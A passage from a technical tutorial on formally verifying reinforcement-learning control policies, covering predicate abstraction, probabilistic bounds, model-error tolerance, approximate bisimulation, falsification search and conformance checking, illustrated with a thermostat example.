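| [19, 20) | heat | [20, 21) | [20, 21) |
| [20, 21) | off | [19, 20) | [19, 20) |
| [21, 22] | off | [20, 21] | [20, 21) and [21, 22] |

The start temperature is in [20, 21). From there the arrows lead only to [19, 20) and back. Neither cell contains a temperature below 18.5, so the property holds. Splitting at 19 alone would have been enough to prove this.

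### Letting failed proofs choose the cells

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000, finds the splits automatically. The program starts with a few large cells and repeats the following steps:

1. It builds the abstract model and looks for a path from a start cell to a cell with a bad state. If there is none, the system is safe.
2. If there is a path, the program asks a solver whether the detailed model has a run that takes the same actions and ends in a bad state. If so, it has found a genuine violation of the detailed model.
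3. If not, the path is spurious. The program splits cells so that this path disappears, and starts again.

One way to choose the split is to work backwards from the violation. On the spurious path in the two-cell thermostat, the heater switches off once and the temperature is then below 18.5. The temperature x one step earlier would have had to satisfy x − 1 < 18.5, or x < 19.5. Splitting at 18.5 and 19.5 is enough for a proof, since no sequence of arrows then leads from the start cell to [18, 18.5).

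Step 2 compares the abstract model only with the detailed one, so refinement will not reveal errors in how the detailed formula describes the room.

### Proofs about trained policies

*Predicate abstraction* defines the cells by a list of conditions, or *predicates*, such as x ≥ 20 or x ≤ y. Two states are in the same cell if exactly the same predicates are true of both, so n predicates give up to 2ⁿ cells. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies this to a trained policy by drawing an arrow only if the policy picks the action that causes the step.

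A small example from that paper has two whole numbers x and y between 0 and 5, and the single predicate x ≥ y. One action lowers x by one and is available only when x ≥ y. To find out whether it can lead from the cell where the predicate is true to the cell where it is false, we ask the solver about

x ≥ y ∧ x′ = x − 1 ∧ x′ < y

The answer is sat, with x = y = 1. For a policy, the query also includes the neural network's formula and requires this action to get the highest score. The step is possible only when x = y, so the arrow disappears if the network picks other actions whenever x = y.

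Unlike an unrolled query, each of these queries contains at most one copy of the network. Z3 still rarely finished when a query included the network. Vinzent and colleagues therefore used Z3 for queries without the network and gave the others to Marabou, which treats the whole-number variables as real numbers. If no real solution exists, no whole-number solution does either. If Marabou returns a fractional value such as x = 1.5, the program runs the query again with x ≤ 1 and with x ≥ 2, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

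They tested the method on planning problems such as Blocksworld, where the agent moves blocks between stacks and must not put too many on the table. Each policy had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. They chose the predicates by hand, and the choice mattered a great deal because large cells make each network query slow, while small cells require too many queries. With well-chosen predicates, they proved the Blocksworld policies safe, and in a sliding-tile puzzle they proved safety from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states. On Racetrack, a driving problem, they could prove safety only once each cell contained a single state. Unrolled queries did worse on every problem except Racetrack, where they reached up to twelve steps. On the other problems, they never got past seven steps in 12 hours.

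*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added automatic refinement. With a learned policy, an abstract path can also be spurious because the policy chooses a different action in the state the run actually reaches. Suppose a thermostat cell covers 19 to 21 degrees, and an abstract path leaves it with the heater off. The policy does keep the heater off at 20.5 degrees, so the abstract transition is correct. But if the run following this path reaches the cell at 19.5 degrees, the policy turns the heater on. The program then adds a predicate that separates the two states, here x < 20.5, where x is the temperature. The policy's actual threshold is 20, so this split only approximates it, and more rounds may be needed. Vinzent and colleagues proved that refinement always ends with a correct answer, given enough time. The proof assumes finitely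 many states, so it does not apply to real-valued temperatures.

They ran the program on 27 policies with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory each.

| Problem | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Time for proofs of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 seconds to 7 hours |
| 6 blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| 8 blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8.1 hours |
| Sliding tiles | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11.1 and 11.7 hours |
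| Transport | 0 | 3 | 0 | – |

For comparison, they translated the same policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose verification tool. nuXmv found violations in the same six unsafe policies, sometimes much faster, but did not prove any policy safe. All six violations were at most four steps long, and unrolled queries work well for violations that short.

*Trainify* changes the training to avoid spurious paths that the policy would cause. The network receives only the abstract cell containing the current state, so it picks the same action everywhere in that cell. When verification fails, the program splits the cells in the counterexample and trains the network further on the smaller ones. This produces a new policy, so the method cannot verify an existing one.

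Replacing the network with decision trees also makes proofs easier. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024), the policy adds up the scores of several decision trees trained to imitate a neural network. Veritas, a specialized tool, decides which arrows exist in the abstract model. It accepts only a range for each variable, so Jain and colleagues encode a condition such as y − x = 3 by adding trees that subtract a large penalty from an action's score whenever the condition is false. The policy can then choose that action only if the condition holds. Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 throughout. The tree policies usually performed about as well as the networks they imitated, and the verification program proved some of them safe within seconds but could not finish verifying the corresponding networks in 12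 hours.

Most of these problems are puzzles, but Jain and colleagues also studied the Turtlebot policies of Amir and colleagues from the previous section. They asked whether the robot would ever hit an obstacle that starts K steps away, rather than checking a single decision. This requires a model of how the laser readings change as the robot moves, and the equations for that change are nonlinear. Jain and colleagues replaced them with a range of possible outcomes for each action that was chosen to include the true outcome. If the ranges include every true outcome, a proof of safety in the model also holds in the robot's environment, but a collision found in the model may be impossible there. They proved one of the neural policies safe, and the time this took did not grow with K.

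### Bounds on probability

An over-approximation of this kind treats every step as either possible or impossible. If an action fails once in a thousand attempts, it can fail every time in the model. So Vinzent and colleagues removed the slippery road from Racetrack, because a car whose actions all fail will always crash. For systems like this, a bound on the probability of failure is more useful than a yes-or-no answer about whether failure is possible.

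An *interval Markov decision process* is a model with finitely many cells in which each arrow has a range of probabilities. The ranges must contain the true probabilities for every state in the cell. A program can then calculate the highest probability of failure that the ranges allow. Let Fₖ(c) be this value for a start in cell c and a run of k steps. It is 1 if c contains a bad state, and F₀(c) is 0 for every other cell. For k ≥ 1,

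Fₖ(c) = max Σ q(c′) · Fₖ₋₁(c′)

where the sum runs over the next cells c′. The maximum is over the choices available in c and over all probabilities q that lie within the ranges and add up to 1. For example, if a machine that is still working fails in each step with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, the chance that it fails within ten steps is at most 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses these models for policies that choose their actions at random. The network sets the probability of each action, and this probability varies within a cell, so the model needs a range of probabilities. Bacci and Parker proved that Fₖ(c) is never lower than the true probability of failure from any state in c. They computed the ranges with mixed-integer programming, an optimization method, instead of an SMT solver.

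Their results show how much a bound can depend on the cells. In one test, an agent uses a paddle to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular cells, the bound on the probability of failure was 0.63. With octagonal cells it was 0, so the policy never fails in that model and the 0.63 came entirely from the shape of the cells. For a car that follows another car for seven steps, the bounds ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings. All are valid, so the lowest is the most useful, but it took 152 minutes to compute, compared with 29 for the highest.

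How a program obtains the probability ranges also affects the result. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a construction that uses a limit on how quickly the dynamics vary between nearby states. This construction can enlarge the set of possible next states to include transitions that never occurred in the sampled data. The ranges for those transitions start at zero because their true probability may be zero.

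*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), the most recent version of policy predicate abstraction, bounds the probability of reaching a bad state in any number of steps. The upper bound comes from the abstract model. An abstract path may be spurious, so for a lower bound the program also has to find runs of the detailed model that match the abstract paths and all begin in the same start state.

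Vinzent and colleagues changed their earlier problems so that random failures were dangerous, for instance by letting blocks fall onto the table. The program finished on 16 of 32 test cases. In six of these, it found the worst-case probability of failure to within 0.04, for example between 0.17 and 0.19. In the other ten, the policies had at least a 0.95 probability of failing from the worst start state. In ten of the 16 unfinished cases, the program had only narrowed the worst-case probability to between 0.1 and 1.

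### Goals the agent should eventually reach

A safety proof does not show that the agent will reach its goal. Jain and colleagues left the sliding-tile puzzle out of their tests because the neural policies for it never reach the goal, although two of those policies have been proved safe. A policy in these problems can also pick an unavailable action, which stops the run, so the agent stays safe but makes no further progress.

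Over-approximation works less well for requirements of the form "the agent eventually reaches the goal". A proof of such a requirement still holds for the real system because every real run has a matching run in the abstract model, and *Trainify* relies on this to check these requirements. For the proof to hold, the real run must also not stop early, and a cell may count as part of the goal only if every state in it is a goal state.

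The abstract model's extra steps can create endless loops. In the four-cell thermostat, the cell [21, 22] has an arrow to itself because a room at exactly 22 degrees cools to 21. The abstract model can follow this arrow forever, so we cannot use these cells to prove that the temperature eventually falls below 21, even though the modelled room always leaves the cell within two steps.

Making 22 a separate cell removes this loop, but splitting cells does not always help. Suppose a robot can start any whole number of steps from its charger and moves one step closer each time, so it always arrives. With finitely many cells, a long enough run must visit some cell twice before the robot arrives. The abstract model can repeat the part of the run between those two visits forever, so no finite division into cells is enough to prove that the robot reaches the charger.

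A better method is to find a number that keeps falling. If n is the distance to the charger and n′ is the distance one step later, the query n > 0 ∧ n′ = n − 1 ∧ (n′ < 0 ∨ n′ ≥ n) is unsat over the integers. Each step from a positive distance therefore lowers it without taking it below zero, and it must eventually reach zero.

### Close predictions are not enough

Many models are built to predict the next state as closely as possible, and such models usually aren't over-approximations. For example, the linear cart-pole model of Bastani and colleagues replaces the sine of the pole's angle θ with θ itself. The error is tiny at 0.05 radians, where the sine is about 0.04998. But the model allows only its own prediction as the next state, so it leaves out nearly every transition that the real cart makes. Condition 3 of the theorem therefore fails, and an unsat result alone implies nothing about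 the cart.

A small error in the model can make the conclusion false. Suppose the thermostat starts at 20 degrees and must never fall below 19. The model alternates between 20 and 19, and the solver returns unsat. A real room that cools by 1.001 degrees instead of 1 breaks the rule on the first step.

Conversely, a model that covers the real dynamics may be a poor simulator. Jain and colleagues' Turtlebot model allows a range of outcomes without specifying which one occurs, so they could not run a policy in it to collect training examples and used a million randomly generated states instead.

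A model that only approximates the dynamics can still help design a policy if the guarantee does not depend on the model. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) builds an interval Markov decision process from data but does not require its intervals to contain the true transition probabilities. It uses the model only to find a policy, then certifies that policy with a separate statistical theorem.

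We can use a close prediction in a solver proof by adding a margin to it. For the thermostat, we could replace x′ = x − 1 with x − 1.01 ≤ x′ ≤ x − 0.99, which allows the drop of 1.001 degrees. The solver then returns sat for "never below 19", meaning it has found a violation, which is correct for that room. "Never below 18.5" still holds with the same margin on heating, because the room starts at 20 and cools only when it is at 20 or above, so it never drops below 18.99.

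## How much error in the model can a proof absorb?

The previous section added a margin of 0.01 degrees to the thermostat model so that it covered a slightly different room. A wider margin covers larger errors in the model, but it also gives the solver more ways to find a violation. Each proof can therefore absorb only a limited amount of error, and for the thermostat we can calculate that limit exactly.

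### Adding the error to the query

Suppose a model predicts the next state f(s, a), and the real next state is never more than ε away from that prediction. The number ε is the *model error*. The real next state is then f(s, a) + w for some unknown w with |w| ≤ ε. We add w to the query as an extra variable, which the solver can set to any value within the bound. For the thermostat that heats below 20 degrees and must keep the room between 18 and 22, the query becomes

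18 ≤ x ≤ 22 ∧ −ε ≤ w ≤ ε ∧ ((x < 20 ∧ x′ = x + 1 + w) ∨ (x ≥ 20 ∧ x′ = x − 1 + w)) ∧ (x′ < 18 ∨ x′ > 22)

This *inflated* transition relation contains every step the real room can take, so by the theorem in the previous section an unsat verdict also holds for the room.

Without w, the next temperature is always between 19 and 21. With w, it is between 19 − ε and 21 + ε. The proof holds exactly when 19 − ε ≥ 18 and 21 + ε ≤ 22, which both reduce to a model error ε of at most one degree. At ε = 1.2 the solver returns sat, with a counterexample such as x = 20 and w = −1.2, which gives a next temperature of 17.8.

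The heater in the first section adds 0.7 degrees on a freezing night and 1.4 on a sunny afternoon. The model predicts a rise of 1 degree, so its errors are 0.3 and 0.4, and the proof covers both. It does not cover the open window, when the room cooled from 18.1 to 17.8 degrees while the model predicted 19.1, an error of 1.3.

In general, the tolerance of an inductive proof is the shortest distance from any predicted next state to the edge of the invariant, so it depends on which invariant we choose. The range from 19 to 21 is also an inductive invariant of the exact model, but the predicted temperatures reach both of its ends, so a proof that uses it tolerates no error. A proof that uses the range from 18.5 to 21.5 tolerates half a degree. Widening the range beyond 18 to 22 does not increase the tolerance, even if the requirement permits it, because an error of more than one degree can outweigh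 the heater and cool the room at every step.

For a larger system, we can't read the tolerance off the formula, but we can find it by querying a solver repeatedly. Raising ε only adds transitions, so an unsat result at one value also holds for every smaller value. We can therefore keep halving the interval between the largest ε that passed and the smallest that failed. If the state has several variables, each can have its own w and bound. This keeps the formula linear, whereas a single limit on the straight-line distance would introduce squares.

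### Predicting a whole run

Another way to use a model is to simulate a run and ask how far the real system can drift from it. Let e(t) be the distance between the real state and the simulated state at time t, with e(0) = 0. Suppose that one step of the model, including the policy, stretches the distance between any two states by at most a factor L, the *Lipschitz constant*. In each step, the existing distance grows by at most this factor and the model adds a new error of at most ε:

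e(t + 1) ≤ L · e(t) + ε

Applying this repeatedly gives e(1) ≤ ε, then e(2) ≤ ε(1 + L), and after T steps

e(T) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 the sum is simply εT. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,378 |

If L is below 1, earlier errors shrink at each step and the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L). If L is above 1, the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful, even when the model's single-step error is small.

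The thermostat has no finite L. From 19.99 degrees the room heats to 20.99, and from 20 degrees it cools to 19, so a gap of 0.01 becomes 1.99 in one step. However close the two temperatures are, the next gap is still about 2 degrees if they are on opposite sides of the threshold. Any policy that switches between separate actions has this problem, including a neural network that picks the highest-scoring action.

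A small model error at each step can lead to a large prediction error within a few steps. If the room from the previous section starts at 20 degrees and cools by 1.001 degrees instead of 1, the model predicts temperatures of 20, 19, 20 and 19, but the real ones are 20, 18.999, 19.999 and 20.999. The policy heats again at 19.999, whereas the model predicted that the room would reach 20 and then cool. After three steps the prediction is wrong by almost two degrees, although the model was never wrong by more than a thousandth of a degree in one step. The room is still within its limits, and the invariant proof still applies because it starts from the real state at every step and only requires the next state to be in the range.

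An unrolled query with a separate w for each step also handles the threshold correctly. The formula contains the policy, so the solver examines both actions wherever an error could change which one the policy chooses.

### Approximate bisimulation

Sometimes tracking works, and engineers can then design a controller on a simple model and transfer it. An *approximate bisimulation* pairs states of the real system with states of the model that are at most a distance d away. Whenever either system can take a step from a paired state, the other must be able to take a step under the same action so that the next states are also a pair. The simulation relation in the previous section required only the model to match the real system's steps, while this one requires matching in both directions but only needs the states to be close. The distance d applies to the whole run, so it corresponds to e(T)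 rather than to the one-step error ε.

Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, proved that a safety guarantee transfers from the model to the real system if the controller keeps the model inside a safe set shrunk on every side by d, the bound on the difference between the two. If d is 0.5 degrees, the model room must stay between 18.5 and 21.5 degrees to guarantee that the real one stays between 18 and 22.

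The theorem constructs a new controller for the real system rather than checking an existing one. In each real state, the new controller takes an action that the model's controller allows in some paired model state. Both systems then take the same action and reach another pair of states. A trained thermostat doesn't guarantee matching actions, because it may heat at 19.999 degrees while its simulated copy is off at 20.

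Slack also takes away some of the controller's freedom. Girard proved that if the designer starts from the most permissive controller for the model, the resulting controller allows every action that is safe for the set shrunk by 2d. It may forbid actions that are safe only for the full set.

Building such a model requires a system in which differences between trajectories shrink over time. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008) studied systems that switch between several modes. They required any two trajectories with the same sequence of modes to converge, and showed that a finite grid of states can then approximate the system to any chosen precision. The condition does not cover trajectories with different sequences of modes, which a threshold policy can produce.

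One of their examples is a DC-DC converter, a circuit that raises a voltage by opening and closing a switch. Differences between its trajectories shrink by only about 0.7% per step, so L is about 0.993 and errors can build up to roughly 140 times their one-step size. Girard and colleagues found that the grid parameter, which limits the rounding error in each step, had to be at most d/145. A grid parameter of about 0.018 gave a precision of 2.6, which they described as "of no practical use". They wanted to keep the state in a region only 0.4 wide and 0.1 high, so shrinking it by 2.6 would leave nothing.

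### Errors in probabilities

If the dynamics are random, the model predicts a probability distribution instead of one next state. The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For example, if a working machine breaks in the next step with probability 0.003 and the model predicts 0.002, the total variation is 0.001. In this part, ε bounds the total variation, so it is a probability rather than a distance.

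Suppose the total variation between the real and the predicted next state is at most ε for every state and every action the policy takes. Then the probabilities of failure within T steps differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If the real system and the model start in the same state, we can draw their next states jointly so that they are equal with probability at least 1 − ε. When they are equal, the policy faces the same situation in both, and we can repeat the draw. The two runs are therefore identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. Identical runs either both fail or both succeed, so the two failure probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

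For ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000 steps. Even if the model never fails within 100 steps, the real system could still fail in up to 9.5% of runs. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves this bound for a probabilistic form of approximate bisimulation, which covers the case above, and shows that no smaller bound holds in general. Its example amounts to a machine that never fails in the model but in reality fails with probability ε at each step. The probability that it has failed by step T is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

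In other systems, the actual error is well below the bound. Bian and Abate modeled the weather at a holiday resort with 1,000 humidity levels instead of a continuous range, and calculated the chance of two rainy days in a row during the next three days. The simplified model gave 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact answer was 0.3658, so the actual error was about a seventh of the guaranteed maximum.

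The bound approaches 1 as the horizon grows, so a small ε may guarantee nothing over unlimited time. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (2016) proves that an arbitrarily small difference in transition probabilities can produce a total variation distance of 1 between infinite runs. For example, if two coins have slightly different probabilities of heads, the share of heads after enough tosses almost certainly shows which coin was tossed.

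For tasks that end, *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives a more useful bound. A run counts only until the agent fails or reaches a state from which it can no longer fail, such as being parked, and the model must identify those states correctly. The probabilities of failure in the model and in the real environment then differ by at most ε times the average number of steps until one of these happens. If a delivery takes 50 steps on average and ε is 0.001, the difference is at most 5 percentage points, even though some deliveries may take far longer. The paper also shows that the bound does not hold if the pairing matches states that can still lead to failure with states that cannot. In its example, three states are all within ε of each other, but their probabilities of eventually reaching the target are 0, ½ and 1.

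Total variation is a poor measure of model error for nearly deterministic systems. If the model predicts exactly 19 degrees and the room is always at 19.001, the two distributions do not overlap and the total variation is 1. Random noise makes them overlap. If the temperature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees and the model's mean is off by 0.001, the total variation is only about 0.001. Even so, the bound on the error grows to 9.5% over 100 steps, while the invariant proof can absorb an error of one degree at every step. However, an invariant proof requires bounded noise, and normally distributed noise is unbounded.

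The same measure can apply to learned models. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) studies a method that uses a learned model to block unsafe actions, and bounds how far that model can differ from the true system in total variation.

### Searching for the smallest change that breaks a controller

Many trained controllers have no known formula small enough for a solver. *Tolerance analysis* instead estimates the limit by looking for small changes in a simulator that make the controller fail. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe the environment by parameters such as vehicle mass or wind strength. They define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter values for which every possible trajectory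 meets the requirement. Computing this set exactly is intractable for neural-network controllers in random environments, so they search for the failing parameters closest to the normal ones.

The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes a change to the parameters, and the lower layer simulates the changed system repeatedly to find its worst trajectory. Each trajectory gets a score for how well it meets the requirement. If a speed must stay above 3 and its lowest value is 5, the score is 2. A negative score means a violation. Both layers use an evolutionary algorithm, which tries a group of candidates and generates the next group near the best ones. A variant also compares the worst trajectory with the worst one under normal conditions, because a large difference may mean that a failure is close.

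Zhang and colleagues compared their method with existing tools that search for the parameters and the trajectory in a single layer. They ran each method three times on six simulated systems, with 10,000 simulations per run. The last three columns show the distance from the normal parameters to the nearest failure found. The distances are normalized and the systems have different parameters, so distances can be compared within a row but not directly between rows.

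| System | What the search changes | One layer | Two layers | Two layers, comparing trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Masses, pole length, pushing force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | Wind, turbulence, gravity | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | Force, response to speed and steering commands | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between two boundaries | Response to speed and steering commands | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
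| Adaptive cruise control | Vehicle mass, acceleration limits of the car ahead | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | Inflow and outflow rates | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The lunar lander results show why an unsuccessful search is not a proof. Three runs of the one-layer search, 30,000 simulations in all, found no failure. With the same budget, the two-layer search found 74 failures, some very close to normal conditions. A search tries finitely many parameter values and finitely many trajectories for each, so a failure can lie between them. On their maps of the results, Zhang and colleagues label the surviving samples as not falsified within the given budget, rather than as safe.

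Each distance in the table is therefore an upper limit on the true tolerance. A solver proof gives a lower limit, because it rules out every failure within its bound. For the thermostat, both limits are one degree. For most trained controllers the limits differ, and neither method shows where between them the true tolerance lies.

The direction of a change matters as well as its size. For the car between two boundaries, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which both parameters are about 17–18% below normal, at a distance of 0.190. The search found no violation there, although another combination failed at 0.156. Reporting only the shortest distance to a violation hides this difference, and a proof that uses one ε for all directions has to assume the worst direction.

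A parameter search also covers only the effects that the simulator includes. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy trained on a poor model looked successful in simulation but was brittle in the laboratory. A sensitivity analysis traced much of the difference to a damping parameter that the model omitted, so no search over the model's existing parameters would have varied it. The variable w in an inflated model covers missing damping as long as the resulting error stays below ε, because the query does not depend on where the error comes from.

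Later work has mainly made the search more efficient or used its results. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) combines simulators of different accuracy. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) searches for whole environments in which a controller fails, such as a track with a particular curve and set of obstacles, and runs the controller as few times as possible. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adds the failures it finds to the training scenarios of a ship-steering agent.

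### CAROL: a certificate for a learned model

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) applies an inflated model to agents whose environment has no known formula. Its system, CAROL, learns a model and a policy together. It certifies a lower bound on the agent's total reward when an adversary can slightly change what the agent observes. CAROL uses *abstract interpretation* instead of an SMT solver, which here means calculating a range for each variable at every step, much like the bound propagation described earlier.

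In one example, a state s starts at 1. The policy's action a equals the observed state, the reward is s + a, and the next state is s + a plus random noise that averages zero. Over two steps, the expected reward is 6. If an adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action is between 0.5 and 1.5. On average, the next state is then between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second action is between 1 and 3, so the expected total reward is between 4 and 8.

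This example assumes an exact model. For a learned one, CAROL widens the range of each predicted next state by the model error, ε_E. With ε_E = 0.1, the second state would be between 1.4 and 2.6 and the second action between 0.9 and 3.1. The guaranteed reward would fall from 4 to 3.8.

The learned model does not always stay within ε_E, so the guarantee includes a correction for the cases where it doesn't. Let R be the true expected reward under the worst adversary, and R̂ the average lower bound that CAROL calculates from N sampled starts. Let δ_E be the probability that the model's error exceeds ε_E in one step. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

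R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) · C

The square-root term accounts for sampling and shrinks as N grows, where Var is the variance of the calculated bounds. The last term accounts for model error and has the same form as the total-variation bound. C depends on the model's largest possible error and contains the same kind of geometric sum as e(T), so it can grow very quickly with the horizon. The published formula for C includes the current state's influence on the next state through the action but omits its direct influence. The correct constant would be larger, but the form of the bound would not change.

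Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant). They chose ε_E to cover 90% of the model's errors, so δ_E is 0.1 and the factor in front of C is already 0.65 at ten steps. The certified rewards they report are values of R̂ before either subtraction, so they are useful for comparing policies but higher than the rewards the theorem guarantees.

In that comparison, CAROL's policies had better certified rewards than policies from three other training methods. They also did well in ordinary runs. Under a simulated attack, CAROL's Ant policy earned an average reward of 5,362, compared with 406 for the training method CAROL builds on. But the certificates weakened quickly as the horizon grew. CAROL could not produce a good certificate for Ant at 10 steps or for HalfCheetah at 20, and a full run lasts 1,000 steps.

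When Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation with the model error ε_E set to zero, the certified rewards rose and Walker2d had reasonable certificates over longer horizons. The overall pattern stayed much the same, so model error was only part of the problem. The adversary also acts at every step, and the calculated ranges include combinations of values that cannot occur together. CAROL carries all of this from one step to the next and has no invariant that would bring the range back to a fixed size.

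### When ε is too large

Fewer policies can pass as ε grows. Suppose we can choose the temperature at which the thermostat switches off. Heating is safe only if the room would still end up between 18 and 22 under the worst error, and the same is true of switching off.

| ε | Heating is safe from | Off is safe from | Switching temperatures that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 21 | 19 to 22 | 19 to 21 |
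| 0.5 | 18 to 20.5 | 19.5 to 22 | 19.5 to 20.5 |
| 1 | 18 to 20 | 20 to 22 | only 20 |
| 1.2 | 18.2 to 19.8 | 20.2 to 21.8 | none |

At ε = 1.2, no policy can pass, so more training won't help. Neither action is safe at 20 degrees. From any other temperature in the range, with either action, some error within the bound puts the room outside the range or at exactly 20.

A single ε may exaggerate the error where it matters, so the real room may still be safe. In the detailed formula from the previous section, the room loses 5% of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If we widen the outdoor range to between −20 and 20 degrees, the simple model's largest error is 1.1. The solver then returns sat, for example with a room at 20 degrees that cools to 17.9.

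But that counterexample is spurious. At 20 degrees with −20 outside, the room loses exactly 2 degrees and ends at 18. It can lose 2.1 only when it starts at 22, and then it ends at 19.9, which is still safe. If we replace the single ε with the detailed formula and let u range from −20 to 20, the solver returns unsat. A bound on w that varies with the temperature can give the same result without including u.

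A more accurate model would not make the thermostat verifiable with the window open, because the room really did fall to 17.8. An ε of 1.3 would include that step, but then no policy passes, so any proof for this heater has to assume that the window stays shut.

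## What do training trajectories tell us about the guarantee?

The last thermostat proof holds only if the window stays shut. We can test such an assumption against the trajectories recorded in training, which may contain thousands of real transitions. They can show that a model is wrong and help us estimate how often. They give much less information about situations that never came up in training. A proof covers those situations, but only as the model describes them.

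### Runs longer than any in training

Training programs usually end an episode after a fixed number of steps, so a policy with a perfect training record could still fail one step later. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) proved that some neural-network policies never fail in a model, however long they run. The program starts from the set of all permitted start states and computes a set containing every state the model can reach in one step, then in two steps, and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The union of these sets is then an inductive invariant, and the policy is safe in the model if the union contains no bad state. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sets are over-approximations and may include states the model can't reach. The program computes them with mixed-integer programming instead of an SMT solver.

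The shape of the sets can determine whether the proof succeeds. In one task, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy either speeds up or slows down. Rectangular sets did not preserve the distance between the cars, so they included collisions that could not happen. Octagonal sets preserved the distance but also recorded each car's position on the road, which increases forever, so the sets never stopped growing. Bacci and colleagues then chose a shape that records the distance and relative speed but not the position, and the proof succeeded.

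| Task | Longest training episode | Policies proved safe | Average step at which the sets stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,000 steps | 11 of 11 | 203 to 237 |
| Car following | 1,000 steps | 20 of 22 | 467 |
| Car following, sensor errors up to 0.05 | 1,000 steps | 5 of 22 | 226 |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 seconds per step | 8,000 steps | 4 of 6 | 27 |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 seconds per step | 8,000 steps | 3 of 6 | 100 |

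These proofs cover runs of any length and every start state in a continuous range. The policies without a proof may also be safe, since a proof attempt could end inconclusively or reach the 300-second limit.

But the proofs apply only to the equations that Bacci and colleagues wrote for the ball, the cars and the cart. In the car-following equations, the car ahead never brakes. A policy that is safe forever in this model might hit a car that brakes. Training in a simulator with the same equations would not reveal the problem either.

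### Checking the model against a log

A log of an agent's runs contains triples (s, a, s′). To check *conformance*, we substitute each triple into the transition relation and ask whether the model allows it. Suppose a room at 19.2 degrees warmed to 19.8 after one step of heating. The exact thermostat model predicts 20.2, so it does not allow this triple. For the inflated model, the question is whether some w satisfies

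−ε ≤ w ≤ ε ∧ 19.8 = 19.2 + 1 + w

The only candidate is w = −0.4, so the model allows the triple if ε is at least 0.4. This check takes a computer almost no time, so we can run it on millions of transitions.

If the model rules out even one logged triple, it does not cover the real dynamics. Such a counterexample can't be spurious, because the transition really happened. But it undermines a particular proof only if s is in the invariant and a is the action the policy takes in s. Many logged triples don't meet these conditions, because most training methods make the agent try random actions. The sensors also have to be accurate enough, since an error of up to 0.2 degrees in each thermometer reading can put the calculated w off by 0.4.

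If the model allows every triple in the log, we know only that it was right about those triples, but the proof needs it to be right throughout the invariant. A good thermostat keeps the room close to 20 degrees, so its log may contain no transitions that start at 18.3, although the proof relies on the model there too. Even a state and action in the log can lead to a different result next time, for instance because the weather has changed.

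### How often could the model be wrong?

A log without failures does limit how often failures happen in similar data. Let p be the probability that the next transition is one the model forbids. If we draw N transitions independently, the probability that none of them is a failure is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN)

If p were greater than ln(1/δ)/N, this probability would be less than δ. So after N transitions without a failure, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that

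p ≤ ln(1/δ)/N

When δ is 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. If 3,000 independent transitions include no failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

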